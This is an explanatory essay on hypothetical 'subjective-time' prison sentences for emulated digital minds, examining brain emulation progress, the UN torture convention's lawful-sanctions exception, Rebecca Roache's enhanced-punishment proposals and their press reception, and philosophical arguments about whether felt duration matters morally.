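# Subjective-time punishment of digital minds and the lawful-sanctions exception to the torture ban

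## Digital minds, subjective time and the legal definition of torture

Subjective-time punishment is a hypothetical form of imprisonment for minds that run on computers. The same program can run faster or slower depending on the hardware, so a state holding such a mind could choose how much the prisoner experiences in each hour of ordinary time, and could fit a very long sentence into a short time. Philosophers have examined such sentences, mostly without endorsing them. The sentences also raise a legal question, because the main treaty against torture, the United Nations' *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* (1984) ("the Convention"), excludes suffering arising from "lawful sanctions" from its definition of torture.

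Suppose a court sentences an offender whose mind runs on a computer to 1,000 years in prison, and orders the prison to run that mind a million times faster than a human brain. The offender would experience all 1,000 years of confinement in less than nine hours.

### Emulation and how far it has got

The offender in this case is an emulation, a digital mind made by scanning a particular brain and reproducing its working in software. (Many writers say "upload" instead. "Digital mind" is the wider term, for any mind that runs on computer hardware.) *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, describes one way to do this. Technicians would preserve the brain in a glass-like state, cut it into thin slices and image the slices under microscopes, finely enough to capture every neuron and every connection between neurons. The scan may well destroy the original brain. They would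 then combine the resulting map with what neuroscientists know about how each type of neuron and synapse (the junction between two neurons) behaves to build a model, and run it on a powerful computer. The emulation might control a robot body or live in a virtual world, which could contain a prison.

Nobody has emulated a human brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), the most thorough survey of the field, distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces a brain's outputs, while an emulation also reproduces their internal causes, at a chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may write just like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory or report that it was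 missing. The difference matters for punishment because a court would want to sentence the offender, not a system that only imitates the offender.

Progress is easiest to measure for the wiring map. The neuron counts below come from *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the web summary of the same survey.

| Animal | Neurons (approx.) | Wiring map at the level of single synapses, late 2025 |
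| --- | --- | --- |
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, from about ten individuals |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, checking under way |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimeter of visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | About one cubic millimeter of temporal cortex |

The human sample is less than a millionth of a brain. It contains about 16,000 cells, and by the time of the survey, people had fully checked the tracing of 104 of them.

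Most of the news in 2026 has been about fly brains. In March the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a software copy of a fly brain, with 139,255 neurons, driving a simulated body that walked and groomed itself. As Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) points out, the model lacks plasticity, the ability of connections to change that lets a brain learn, so it cannot form memories. A prisoner built this way could not remember the previous day. In September a larger map covered the male fly's brain and central nervous system; Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. Hobbyists soon had versions of it playing video games, and one Reddit user worried that people were torturing the virtual fly.

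The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault answered that worry in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), writing that "We have not uploaded flies" and that the virtual fly brains are not conscious. The wiring map gives the number of connections between any two neurons, but not the exact strength of a synapse, its delay, or the electrical properties of individual cells. Modelers have to guess these, borrow them from the literature or fit them. The best-known fly model, from 2024, gave every neuron the same settings and scaled all the connections by one constant, which its makers found by trial and error. It is impressive that the model produced even simple behaviors, but it is far from reproducing a particular fly.

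A large project now has a similar-sounding aim for humans. Stanford University announced in November 2026 that it would build a "digital twin" of the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, gathered over five years. By the definitions above, this looks like simulation, because such scanners cannot pick out individual neurons and a model trained on a hundred people is not a copy of any one of them.

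None of this engineering would settle whether an emulation feels anything. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, distinguishes biological theorists, who hold that consciousness is essentially biological and so no computer could have it, from functionalists, who hold that it depends on causal organization, whatever the material. Chalmers leans toward the functionalists because of a thought experiment. Surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that duplicate exactly what each neuron did. The person's behavior never changes, and they continue to say that they are conscious. If consciousness disappeared suddenly, replacing a single tiny component would have ended it. If it faded, the person would at some stage have lost much of their experience without noticing, while functioning as well as ever. Chalmers finds both outcomes hard to believe and concludes that consciousness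 would most plausibly survive to the end. A biological theorist can still accept one of these strange outcomes, and Chalmers admits that no consciousness meter exists to settle the matter.

A prison sentence punishes nobody unless somebody undergoes it. So assume from here on that emulations are conscious. Assume also that what happens to them matters as much as what happens to anyone else, which is what Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose in their principle of "substrate non-discrimination": two beings with the same functioning and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one consists of silicon and the other of cells. (Whether the emulation is the same person as the human who committed the crime is a further problem, and a hard one.)

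### Subjective and objective time

Objective time is time as measured by a clock in the outside world. Subjective time is the amount of experience a mind goes through, measured by how long a normal human brain would need for that experience. The two hardly differ for human prisoners, which is why no criminal code distinguishes them. For an emulation, they differ whenever the computer runs faster or slower than the original brain did. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an emulation running a thousand times faster than a normal brain, so that each second outside corresponds to about 17 minutes of subjective time. The emulation watches through a camera as somebody drops a coffee mug, and it finishes the morning newspaper and sends a few emails before the mug reaches the floor.

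The number of times faster that an emulation runs, compared with the brain it came from, is its speed-up factor. The conversion is then a single division:

objective duration = subjective duration / speed-up factor

In the court's case, this gives 1,000 years / 1,000,000 = 0.001 years, or about 8.8 hours. Bostrom and Yudkowsky use the same factor but round more roughly, putting a subjective year at 31 seconds and a millennium at 8.5 hours.

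The factor of a million comes from comparing nerves with physical limits. The fastest observed neurons fire about 1,000 times a second, and the fastest nerve fibers carry signals at 150 meters per second, around half a millionth of the speed of light. Bostrom and Yudkowsky infer that one could in principle build a brain that computes a million times faster than ours without making it smaller or changing its software. Their claim is about physical possibility and is not a forecast. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale model would need about 10 exaFLOP/s, or 10^19 arithmetical operations per second. If the computation required rises in proportion to speed, carrying out the court's order would take 10^25 operations per second. Smaller factors would need less computing power and could still produce very long sentences. At a factor of 1,000, a prisoner would experience 1,000 years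 in one calendar year.

An order that named only a number of years would be ambiguous. Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask what a four-year sentence should mean for an emulation. Four years of outside time might contain many millennia of experience, and four years of experience might take only a couple of days. The court in the example avoids this ambiguity by fixing both the subjective length and the factor.

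Subjective time in this sense is different from a person's impression of how fast time is passing, which can be distorted. People misjudge the hour, and a stimulant can make an afternoon seem much longer than it was. Bostrom and Yudkowsky explain the drug case by suggesting that the brain probably keeps computing at about its usual speed but moves more quickly from thought to thought, spending less time on each. In a sped-up emulation, all processing accelerates together, so the emulation has no sense of hurry and, if anything, sees a very slow world outside. Philosophers disagree about whether a count of processing steps captures how long an experience lasts. The conversion formula doesn't settle that question, since it calculates only the quantity the definition specifies.

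### Torture and ill-treatment in the Convention

The Convention has been in force since June 26, 1987, and the United Nations treaty record lists 176 parties. Its first article contains what Northeastern University School of Law's *Freedom from Torture*, a research guide to the subject, calls the most precise and widely cited definition of torture in international law. The definition has four parts. (The guide counts three, because it takes the suffering and the intention together.)

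Article 1 requires severe pain or suffering, and expressly covers both physical and mental forms. The inclusion of mental suffering matters for an emulation, which has no biological body to injure. In a human case, *Cantoral-Benavides v. Peru*, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that acts causing severe psychological or moral suffering can be torture without physical violence.

Suffering is torture only if someone inflicts it intentionally. A prison accident, however terrible, is not torture, and neither is a software fault that leaves an emulation running at the wrong speed overnight.

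To count as torture, the suffering must be inflicted for a certain kind of purpose. Article 1 explicitly mentions punishing the victim for something that the victim or a third person has done or is suspected of having done. It also mentions getting information or a confession, intimidating or coercing the victim or a third person, and any reason based on discrimination.

Finally, a public official, or another person acting in an official capacity, must inflict the suffering, instigate it, consent to it or acquiesce in it.

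The thousand-year sentence is plainly official and punitive. The speed-up is also deliberate, although a government could argue that it intended only the confinement, not any severe suffering that came with it. But the same could be said of much ordinary imprisonment, and the drafters ended the definition with a lawful-sanctions clause, which exempts "pain or suffering arising only from, inherent in or incidental to lawful sanctions". Lawyers dispute how much the clause excuses, and especially which law a sanction must satisfy to count as lawful.

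The lawful-sanctions clause appears only in Article 1. Article 16 requires states to prevent cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment that does not amount to torture ("ill-treatment"), and it has no exception for lawful sanctions. So a punishment may fall outside the definition of torture and still come under Article 16.

According to Northeastern University School of Law, ill-treatment involves less suffering than torture and need not serve any particular purpose. The victim does not have to prove specific intent either, but the treatment must still reach a minimum level of severity. In *Ireland v. United Kingdom* (1978), the European Court of Human Rights, which applies a separate European treaty with its own ban on both, ruled that interrogators had committed ill-treatment but not torture when they kept detainees in stress positions, subjected them to noise and deprived them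 of food, drink and sleep. The court has been more willing to find torture in later judgments.

The same court decides whether treatment is severe enough by looking at all the circumstances, including its physical and mental effects, the victim's age and health, and how long it lasted. In every case the court has decided so far, the treatment had a single duration, but the emulated prisoner's punishment lasts 8.8 hours in objective time and 1,000 years in subjective time.

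Whether the court had any good reason to impose such a sentence is a separate question from whether the Convention allows it, and is usually discussed in terms from the philosophy of punishment. Retributivism is the view that punishment is justified because the offender deserves it, in proportion to the wrong. Proportionality is the requirement that the severity of a punishment match the seriousness of the crime. Many people who reject retributivism still accept proportionality as a limit on what the state may do.

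## The proposed punishments

The best-known discussion of such sentences began as a complaint that a punishment was too light for the crime. In August 2013 an English court gave the mother and stepfather of four-year-old Daniel Pelka life sentences for his murder, with a minimum of 30 years in prison. The couple had beaten and starved him, held him under water until he lost consciousness and locked him in a tiny room. On the day of the sentencing Rebecca Roache, then a philosopher at Oxford University, published *Enhanced punishment* on the university's Practical Ethics blog. She called the penalty "almost laughably inadequate" and asked how technology could make such punishments harsher without drastic changes to UK law.

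Roache rejected the death penalty and assumed that retributive punishment was appropriate in this case. She also described the sentence she wanted technology to improve on as the most severe available in the UK. This was wrong, because a court can impose a harsher one on a murderer, a whole life order with no chance of parole. She accepted the mistake when readers pointed it out.

### Roache's four technologies

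Roache suggested extending prisoners' lives, uploading their minds and speeding them up, altering their perception of time, and replacing prison officers with robots. Of these proposals, only uploading requires a digital mind.

If medicine could stop people aging, a life sentence might last several hundred years. Roache acknowledged that this would cost the state more, though she thought the contributions of a longer-lived workforce might cover it. (The legal scholars Haigh and Bagaric had already asked what longer lives should mean for sentencing.) The longer sentence might not be a harsher punishment. Roache noted in a 2014 interview, excerpted on the blog Afflictor, that most prisoners on death row in the US appeal to have their sentences reduced to life imprisonment, so they apparently think a long time in prison is better than death. For somebody who would otherwise die in prison, the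 extra years replace death and may be a benefit. But this reasoning doesn't apply to an emulation that the state releases at the end of its term, because the extra centuries delay its freedom without saving it from death.

The sped-up emulation described earlier would live through 1,000 years in about eight and a half hours, figures Roache took from Bostrom. Life extension would also make a prisoner live through centuries of confinement, but those centuries would pass in real time. Roache added a second stage, in which the emulation would spend a few more hours on treatment and rehabilitation. At a million times normal speed, each of those hours contains about 114 subjective years. The offender could then return to a biological body, if that became possible, or live in exile in a simulated world. Roache doubted that philosophers would ever settle whether scanning transfers a person or only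 copies them, and so doubted that uploading could be used as a punishment in practice.

Roache wrote that uploading would be "much cheaper for the taxpayer" than keeping a prisoner alive for 1,000 years. No state pays for 1,000-year terms now, so the sentence that Daniel's killers received would be a more useful comparison. *How radical life extension will transform how we think about punishment*, a later profile of Roache in The Long and Short, puts the cost of a prison place at more than £30,000 a year, so 30 years would cost at least £900,000. She gave no estimate for scanning a brain or for the computing.

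Any saving would also depend on letting the offender out the same day. In Motherboard's *Could altering punishment with psychoactive drugs fix overcrowded prisons*, David Muhlhausen, a criminal-justice expert, responded to the idea by saying that one of the main benefits of prison is that it takes violent people off the streets. A sentence of eight and a half hours would keep an offender off the streets only for that long, and the public would then have to trust that the rehabilitation had worked.

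Roache collected psychological research on altered time perception. Time seems to pass slowly for children and for people who are frightened, have taken certain drugs, are practicing mindfulness meditation, or whose body temperature has fallen. She thought that designers could use such findings to build prisons for the worst criminals, where sentences would pass "as slowly and monotonously as possible". These prisons would distort the perception of time without adding experience to the term, whereas speeding up an emulation or extending a life would add experience. Roache did not say that such prisons would save money, and it is hard to see how they could if the terms stayed the same length.

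Unlike every other method here, robot guards would change the conditions of imprisonment rather than how long it lasts or seems to last. Roache argued that human staff have an interest in keeping prisoners fairly content, because they have to deal with them every day and stay safe, whereas a prison run by robots could be as unpleasant as the law allowed. David Wallace, who objected in the comments to the whole project of adding suffering, also doubted this account of prisons, noting that many with human guards have been very cruel.

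### False memories and slowed minds

Other writers have imagined giving an offender the memory of a prison term instead of the term itself. In an episode of *Star Trek*, an alien people called the Argrathi convict a Starfleet officer named O'Brien, implant in his mind the memory of 20 years in a lonely, dirty cell, and release him within hours. Neatorama's *Technology Could Make Star Trek Real by Making Prison Life Hell* (2014) mentions the episode in connection with Roache, who has cited an episode of the series, probably this one, as a forerunner of her uploading scenario. The resemblance is looser than she suggests, because a sped-up emulation would live through every day of its sentence, while O'Brien never lived through the 20 years he remembers.

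The idea was revived in 2024 by Cognify, an unbuilt concept from Hashem Al-Ghaili, a molecular biologist who makes films about science. According to Verdict, a prisoner could choose between an ordinary sentence and a brain implant that delivers artificial memories, generated by AI and tailored to the crime and to the prisoner's brain. The implant would also induce guilt and regret, and the procedure would take minutes. Al-Ghaili presents it as rehabilitation and expects it to save money on buildings, staff and security. LADbible's *Scientist teases virtual prison where individuals can serve decades* quotes him telling Wired that it could be ready in under a decade if scientists can overcome the ethical restrictions on testing it.

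That looks optimistic. The Star's *Cognify prison of the future where AI rewires prisoners brain* (2025) supports the concept by noting that researchers have implanted false memories in mice and, in 2018, transferred a memory from one marine snail to another. Neither result is close to writing years of coherent human life into somebody's brain.

Cognify also mixes false memories of years with actual years of experience. According to KOC, a Taiwanese site, time in the prisoner's mind would pass more slowly than in real life, and the prisoner would go through several years of artificial memories in a few minutes. If this means that the prisoner would later remember years that never happened, it might be possible in a biological brain. If it means that the prisoner would actually experience those years, fitting five years into five minutes would require a speed-up factor of about 526,000. Living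 neurons can't work that fast, so the prisoner would have to be an emulation.

False memories change what a prisoner remembers afterward, whereas distorted time perception changes how long a real prison term feels while it lasts. Unlike the extra years from life extension, the falsely remembered years never happen.

Engineering Ethics Blog (2025) rejected Cognify with an argument from C. S. Lewis, who held that replacing punishment with therapy sounds merciful but strips offenders of their rights as human beings. Lewis's argument is strongest against compulsory treatment. Cognify is supposed to be voluntary, but somebody choosing between ten years in a cell and ten minutes under an implant is under great pressure. The blog also maintains that the human intellect is immaterial, which, if true, would presumably rule out emulations too.

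One could also run an emulation more slowly than a brain. At one-hundredth of normal speed, it would experience six months while 50 years passed outside, and would come out to find most of the people it knew old or dead. The prisoner would be punished by what it missed, rather than by how much it went through, as in a sped-up sentence. Nobody seems to have proposed slowing as a punishment in its own right. *The future of punishment* (Roache, 2014) mentions the nearest case, a method of "freezing" criminals in time in Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, but the purpose of that method is to delay their punishment.

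Slowing an emulation would have the opposite effect to giving a prisoner a drug that makes the hours crawl. The slowed emulation would see the outside world race past, and would come out after decades feeling that it had been away for months. Life extension would also put a prisoner's release far into the future, but the prisoner would live through all the years in between. A prisoner given false memories would go home the same day believing that years had passed.

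| Method | Time on the calendar | What the prisoner goes through | Digital mind needed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Life extension | Centuries | Centuries | No |
| Sped-up emulation | Hours | Centuries | Yes |
| Distorted time perception | The ordinary term | The ordinary term, which seems longer | No |
| False memories | Minutes or hours | Minutes or hours, remembered as years | No |
| Slowed emulation | Decades | Months | Yes |
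| Robot guards | The ordinary term | The ordinary term, in worse conditions | No |

### The Aeon interview and the press

Roache's post drew some early criticism, and BioEdge's *Death's too good for these crims, says Oxford bioethicist* treated it as a set of recommendations. The ideas reached a much larger audience in March 2014, when the online magazine Aeon published Ross Andersen's interview with Roache and two colleagues, Anders Sandberg and Hannah Maslen.

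The drug that came to dominate the coverage came up in Andersen's interview with Roache. Her post had mentioned psychoactive drugs only as evidence that perceived time can vary. Andersen asked her whether it would be unethical to tinker with the brain of someone who had tortured and murdered a child so that they experienced a 1,000-year sentence. In the excerpt that Gizmodo Australia published, Roache answers that some drugs distort people's sense of time, and so "you could imagine developing a pill or a liquid" that made someone feel they were serving such a sentence. She had found no prison that had tried anything like this. The closest practice she knew of was in interrogation, where constant or irregular light stops people from telling the time of day and makes them more dependent on the interrogator.

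Roache offered no evidence that a drug could make a night seem like a millennium, which is a far stronger effect than making an afternoon drag. Such a drug would also not be a lesser version of uploading. Luke Davies, in *Reconsidering the Ethics of Enhanced Punishment* on the Practical Ethics blog, argued that both the pill and uploading would be torture, but he assumed the pill would speed up the prisoner's mental processes, leaving the prisoner alone with their thoughts while the world lagged behind. A pill that only distorted the sense of time would not speed up thought.

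Andersen also asked whether any crime could justify imprisonment forever, and suggested Hitler as a test. Roache thought it hard to find one. Gawker's *In the Future, Jail Will Be Eternal Life in an "Artificial Hell"* quotes her as saying that even one life term for every person killed in the Second World War would eventually end. The only sort of "supercrime" she could see qualifying was deliberately setting up an experiment that might destroy the planet and all future generations. She thought life extension might one day count as medical treatment, and that denying it to prisoners would then be inhumane. She also asked whether people consider imprisonment humane only because they are used to it, and said the goal was to look at today's punishments "through the lens of the future".

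Most of this was lost in the press coverage. A Daily Mail story, reprinted in the Sunday Times (Sri Lanka) as *Could we condemn criminals to suffer for hundreds of years?*, attributed the ideas to "scientists at Oxford University". Andersen had written in his own introduction that private prison firms might one day develop time-slowing drugs, and that humans could soon be able to create "an artificial hell". The Mail presented the first remark as a finding of the team's research and used the second to describe what the team was working on. Roache had said that one could imagine a pill, but the Mail reported her as saying that society might not be far off developing one. HuffPost UK's *In The Future Prisoners Could Be Made To Literally Serve 1,000 Year* was more careful, and warned readers that quotations out of context can sound more declarative than the speaker meant.

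The Long and Short reports that someone on Twitter responded by comparing Roache to the Nazi doctor Josef Mengele, and that a commenter wanted to extend her life on the rack. The profile, which is mostly sympathetic to her, also says that prisoners given the pill would be back on the streets the next day, for the price of a pill and a bed. In her original post, however, Roache claimed a saving only for uploading.

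### Who endorses what

Roache replied at the end of March 2014 in *The future of punishment*. She wrote that she endorsed none of the methods and was considering them as "an exercise in philosophy", not as a plan for reform. She asked, for example, what makes a punishment inhumane, and whether prison terms should grow as people live longer, just as fines have grown as people have become richer. Some of her examples had nothing to do with making punishment worse, such as whether a prison would be entitled to surgically remove a prisoner's phone without consent if everyone had one implanted under the skin.

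A reader named James objected that the first post had certainly sounded like advocacy. In it, Roache had written that life imprisonment for Daniel's killers seemed "like a walk in the park", and had assumed that some prisoners deserved worse. Roache accepted the objection. She replied that the post was much more emotional than her usual writing, and that if she had known how many people would read it, she would have taken more care to separate raising an idea from endorsing it. She also added a note to the top of the original post.

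James had a point. Roache ended her 2013 post by saying that technology offers untapped ways to punish the worst criminals more severely "without resorting to inhumane methods", and in the comments she referred to "my proposals". But she also wrote there, months before the Aeon interview, that she did not advocate torture and would not support any technique that turned out to be inhumane. Her position in 2013 looks like conditional interest, expressed with a lot of anger about a murdered child, though it has been clear since March 2014.

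Roache explained the puzzle for retributivists best in *More cyborg justice*, an April 2014 interview with a blogger called André. She argued that Daniel's killers are suffering less than he did, because nobody would choose his fate over 30 years in prison. The law forbids anything much worse than prison because it would be inhumane. Retributivists therefore have to accept that some terrible crimes go underpunished, unless technology can make a sentence more severe while keeping it humane. When she wrote the first post, Roache thought that a pure retributivist would have to endorse such a technology if it existed. By 2014 she was less sure, because it is often unclear whether a change makes a punishment more severe, or at what point it becomes inhumane. She said that she was not a pure retributivist, although she thought that any system of punishment had to take account of what people deserve.

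She also described a drug that would make an offender feel intense empathy and remorse. The experience might be unpleasant enough to satisfy retributivists without the offender having to spend decades in prison. She was unsure whether this would be more humane than prison, but the proposal shows that she was interested in replacing long sentences as well as lengthening them.

Sandberg defended her in the comments under Davies's article, complaining that journalists and bloggers were copying one another's reports and making her look like "a ruthless retributionist". His own view is further than hers from what the headlines described. He finds rehabilitation and keeping dangerous people away from the public more plausible reasons for punishment than retribution, and adding suffering serves neither purpose. He wrote that deliberately making prison worse "seems hard to justify". Owen Schaefer,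 who commented on the original post, thought that uploading or altered perception could amount to psychological torture. Among the people publicly associated with these ideas, only Al-Ghaili actively promotes one, as a voluntary alternative to prison.

Roache, Sandberg and Maslen were meanwhile writing a paper, "Cyborg justice: punishment in the age of transformative technology". They presented some of it at a work-in-progress meeting in Oxford, and a Practical Ethics write-up of the meeting discusses whether refusing life extension to prisoners would harm them. The paper seems never to have been published. It was still unfinished when The Next Web (2018) republished the Long and Short profile, and Roache said of it, "Really it's a book". The original post appeared in a 2016 Oxford University Press collection, *Philosophers Take On the World*, according to the bibliography in Philosophie.ch's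 *Rebecca Roache*.

Since 2020, lawyers and philosophers working in this area have mostly written about "neurorights" (proposed legal protections for the brain and mind) and about whether a prisoner can freely consent to treatment that alters the brain. This work applies directly to drugs and implants, but less so to a sentence that changes only how fast the prisoner's mind runs. No substantial academic defense of such a sentence seems to have appeared.

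### Whether to discuss such punishments at all

Some critics objected to the way Roache raised the subject, whatever her own views. Ari Schulman made this case in The New Atlantis in March 2014. He accused Oxford's practical ethicists of habitually imagining something terrible that biotechnology could do, giving all the arguments for it and almost none against, and then saying that they are only asking questions. He compared them to Herman Kahn, the strategist known for calmly analyzing nuclear war in terms of "megadeaths". Schulman thought that people who claim to be exposing a dangerous path actually focus everyone's attention on it so much that they forget they could take another.

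Roache argued in her defense that somebody should assess dangerous technologies before they arrive. She had made this argument in a 2008 academic paper, long before the row, and she said on Twitter that it was good to explore such ideas "before a politician does". She later told The Long and Short that new technologies might end up in the justice system by default, whether or not anyone had thought about them. She answered the charge that only an evil person could think up such punishments by saying that science fiction writers had thought of them first and nobody considers those writers evil.

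Schulman said in the comments that he had no objection to far-reaching discussion of future technology, provided that participants were honest about their commitments and tried in good faith to represent competing views. He was right that the 2013 post does not meet this standard. He went slightly too far in saying that it contained no ethical objection at all, since Roache concedes in her last paragraph that what counts as humane is debatable, although she had edited that paragraph after Schaefer raised the problem of torture. She also conceded much of the same point to James.

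His larger claim, that such discussion makes the punishments easier to accept, has less support. The public response in 2014 was mostly horror, some of it directed at existing prisons. Pacific Standard's *Radical Life Extension and Time-Slowing Drugs* called both the ideas and current sentencing outrageous, which is close to the reaction Roache said she wanted. There is no sign that any government has taken up the ideas. But they have spread further than the disclaimers. In June 2021, seven years after Roache said she endorsed none of these methods, Murdock still told readers in *The Future Of Prison Might Be 1,000-Year Sentences* that Roache's team wanted to create a time-slowing pill.

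## How long a sped-up sentence lasts for the one who serves it

Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagined a four-year sentence for an emulation. How long it would last for the prisoner depends on whether the court counts objective or subjective time. At a speed-up factor of 1,000, four objective years would be 4,000 subjective years. Four subjective years would be over in about 35 hours at that speed, and in about two minutes at a factor of a million.

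Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought that familiar ethical norms could not easily settle whether to measure a sentence in outside time or in the prisoner's subjective time. The same problem comes up in medicine if a human and a fast AI are both in pain, and a doctor must decide whether the AI should be treated first because it goes through more pain in each second of delay. As a possible answer, they state a Principle of Subjective Rate of Time, under which "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts" when the duration of an experience matters in its own right. They say they are not arguing for this principle. It also does not cover purposes of a sentence that depend on outside time, such as keeping an offender away from the public.

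### What fear and drugs do to time

The principle concerns how fast a mind runs, so it does not cover a drug that only makes an hour seem longer. A drug would add experience to the hour only if it sped up the brain's basic computations, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky doubt that even cocaine does this.

Fear looks like a better candidate for a real change of speed, because people who survive accidents often, though not always, say that everything happened in slow motion. Jason Schukraft's 2020 report for the research group Rethink Priorities mentions a survey of 28 pilots who had ejected from their aircraft, 15 of whom said that time had slowed. Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman (2007), in *Does Time Really Slow Down during a Frightening Event?*, tested the idea by dropping people off a tower. They reasoned that if fear really sped up the brain, frightened people could see flicker that is normally too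 fast to detect.

Researchers built a wrist-worn display that alternated a digit with its negative image. At low speeds the digit is easy to read, but above a certain speed the two images blend into a blank field. The researchers measured each participant's limit on the ground, which averaged 47 milliseconds per alternation by day and 33 at night. They then made each alternation 6 milliseconds shorter than that limit and released the participant, who fell backward 31 meters into a net in 2.49 seconds.

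Seven participants also used a stopwatch to show how long a fall lasted. They gave an average of 2.17 seconds when they imagined falling after watching somebody else do it, and 2.96 seconds, or 36% longer, when they remembered their own fall. If their vision had sped up by 36%, a display alternating every 41 milliseconds would have looked like one alternating every 56, which an average daytime participant could read. The researchers calculated that participants should then have identified 79% of the digits, but they did no better than a control group that stayed on the ground. Stetson and colleagues suggest that fear lays down richer memories, which later make the event seem to have lasted longer.

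Seven people is a small sample, and their estimates were only about 19% longer than the actual fall. The experiment is also better evidence against faster vision than against faster thought, since thought could speed up without vision doing so. Still, it doesn't support the idea that the whole mind speeds up.

Other studies of fear have had mixed results. According to *The mind's clock in sport*, a 2026 review, novice skydivers who felt more fear remembered the jump as longer, while those who felt more excitement remembered it as shorter. In *Anxiety makes time pass quicker while fear has no effect*, anxious people underestimated intervals. People can also feel that time is passing slowly without judging that more of it has passed. In *Distortions to Passage of Time Judgements (POTJ) due to virtual threat*, participants with stronger bodily arousal felt that time was passing more slowly,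 but their arousal did not predict how long they thought the session had lasted. The same seems true of boredom, which is probably closer to prison life than falling off a tower is. Schukraft describes a study in which bored people circling numbers said that time dragged, but estimated its length as accurately as people who were not bored.

The drug studies fit Bostrom and Yudkowsky's guess fairly well. Psilocybin, the hallucinogen in magic mushrooms, makes time seem slow. *Effects of psilocybin on time perception and temporal control of behavior* (Shebloski and Broadway, 2016) discusses an experiment in which it made people worse at producing intervals longer than three seconds and at tapping along to beats more than two seconds apart. The experimenters blamed memory and decision-making, since a faster internal clock should have disturbed short intervals too. *Subjective time under altered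 states of consciousness in ayahuasca users* summarizes an older study in which people on LSD or mescaline all reported losing their sense of time but judged intervals of up to a second normally. In the placebo-controlled trial *The effects of microdose LSD on time perception*, tiny doses led older adults to overshoot when they reproduced intervals longer than 1.6 seconds, even though their state of consciousness did not reliably change.

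These effects involve seconds, and none of the studies shows that anyone had more experience per second. At best, the pill Roache imagined would make a night seem long.

### Same experience, same badness

With an emulation, the rate of processing itself changes. The case that this matters morally rests mostly on thought experiments. *Subjective Duration* (Lee 2013), a draft philosophy paper, describes a choice between two hour-long sessions of equally intense pain. Just before one of them, all the processing in the person's brain doubles in speed, so that the hour will be just like two ordinary hours of pain. The common-sense choice is the session at normal speed, although both last an hour by the clock and are equally intense at each moment.

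In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen sets out a more general version of this argument to attack it. In his example, tiny probes record all the activity in a woman's nervous system from birth to death. After she dies, people use the recordings to simulate her life several times at different speeds. One run takes less than an hour and another takes decades. Every copy has the same experiences in the same order, and none can tell how fast it is running. Many people conclude that the copies' lives feel equally good or bad, and so are equally good or bad as far as feelings go. If so, clock time can't be what matters. By the same reasoning, a 1,000-year sentence in a virtual prison would be as bad for an emulation that served it in nine hours as for one that served it in 1,000 years.

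*The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis in bioethics, describes a case in which someone lifts a headset off your head and tells you that your whole life so far was an arcade game lasting a few minutes. It is hard to accept that all your grief and happiness counted only as much as a few minutes of experience. The author would not trade one second of agony for half a second containing a million subjective years of agony.

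Schukraft instead argues by analogy with an electric shock, which matters because of how much it hurts, not how strong the current is. The analogy suggests that if the felt intensity of a pain counts, its felt duration should too. Mogensen responds in *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, a plainer summary of his paper. He compares the strength of the current to the time a hand spends on a hot stove, and the felt intensity to the time the burning sensation lasts. The sensation is what matters, but a clock can measure how long it lasts. This seems right, so the case for counting felt duration depends on the thought experiments.

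### What felt duration could be

Mogensen's main strategy is to ask what subjective duration is, and then whether anyone would care about it for its own sake. Subjective duration can't just be a belief about how much time has passed, because someone who is in pain for six minutes and thinks it was five has still had six minutes of pain. It also can't be a feeling that time is dragging, because an emulation that always runs fast would find its own pace normal. So Mogensen looks at theories of why time sometimes seems slow to humans, and considers minds in which the cause is permanently stronger.

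Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips argue that accidents seem to happen in slow motion because people are aware of how fast events move compared with their own thoughts, so the world seems slow when their thoughts race. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour felt that the car took five minutes to stop, when it took a few seconds. Mogensen finds this explanation plausible as psychology, but he sees no reason why racing thoughts would make a pain worse. In his view, someone with a burned hand does not suffer twice as much because they happen to be thinking twice as fast. Faster thinking might make them dread the pain more or pay it more attention, but that would change its intensity, not its duration. He thinks much the same reply works against Simon Prosser, who explains the pace of time by the opportunities for action that a person perceives.

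The theory also fits a sped-up prisoner awkwardly. If the prison is virtual and runs at the same speed as the inmate, the surroundings change at their usual rate relative to the inmate's thoughts, so nothing seems slow.

The author of the thesis accepts that subjective time comes down to the speed of thought, but argues that Mogensen has picked the wrong thoughts. Racing thoughts are something that a person experiences. If one sped up a person's mental processes one at a time, then at some point the person would stop noticing racing thoughts and start to see the world in slow motion. At that point, the thesis argues, one has sped up the person who is having the experiences. We should therefore add up well-being over amounts of the person instead of over clock time. If E(t) is how good or bad an experience is at clock time t, the usual total is

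∫ E(t) dt

and the thesis replaces it with

∫ E(t) T′(t) dt

where T′(t) is how fast the subject's own mental stream is advancing. For an emulation running at a constant speed, T′ is simply the speed-up factor, so a factor of a million makes the same nine hours a million times worse.

When the author put this to him, Mogensen objected that people might be their feelings at least as much as their thoughts. The author takes this objection seriously but has a good answer. A sped-up brain fires more neurons and processes more of any hormone in an hour than one running at normal speed. If we add up feelings by clock time, feeling becomes the only thing in the brain whose rate can never change. Nobody has observed this exception, which results from the choice of measure.

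Another theory of felt duration treats experience as a series of separate frames, like a film. The 19th-century biologist Karl Ernst von Baer proposed it, and Carla Merino-Rajme has defended a modern version in which an event feels longer the more frames it fills. People watching a spinning disk in steady light sometimes see it turn backward, as wheels do in films, which suggests that vision takes in separate frames.

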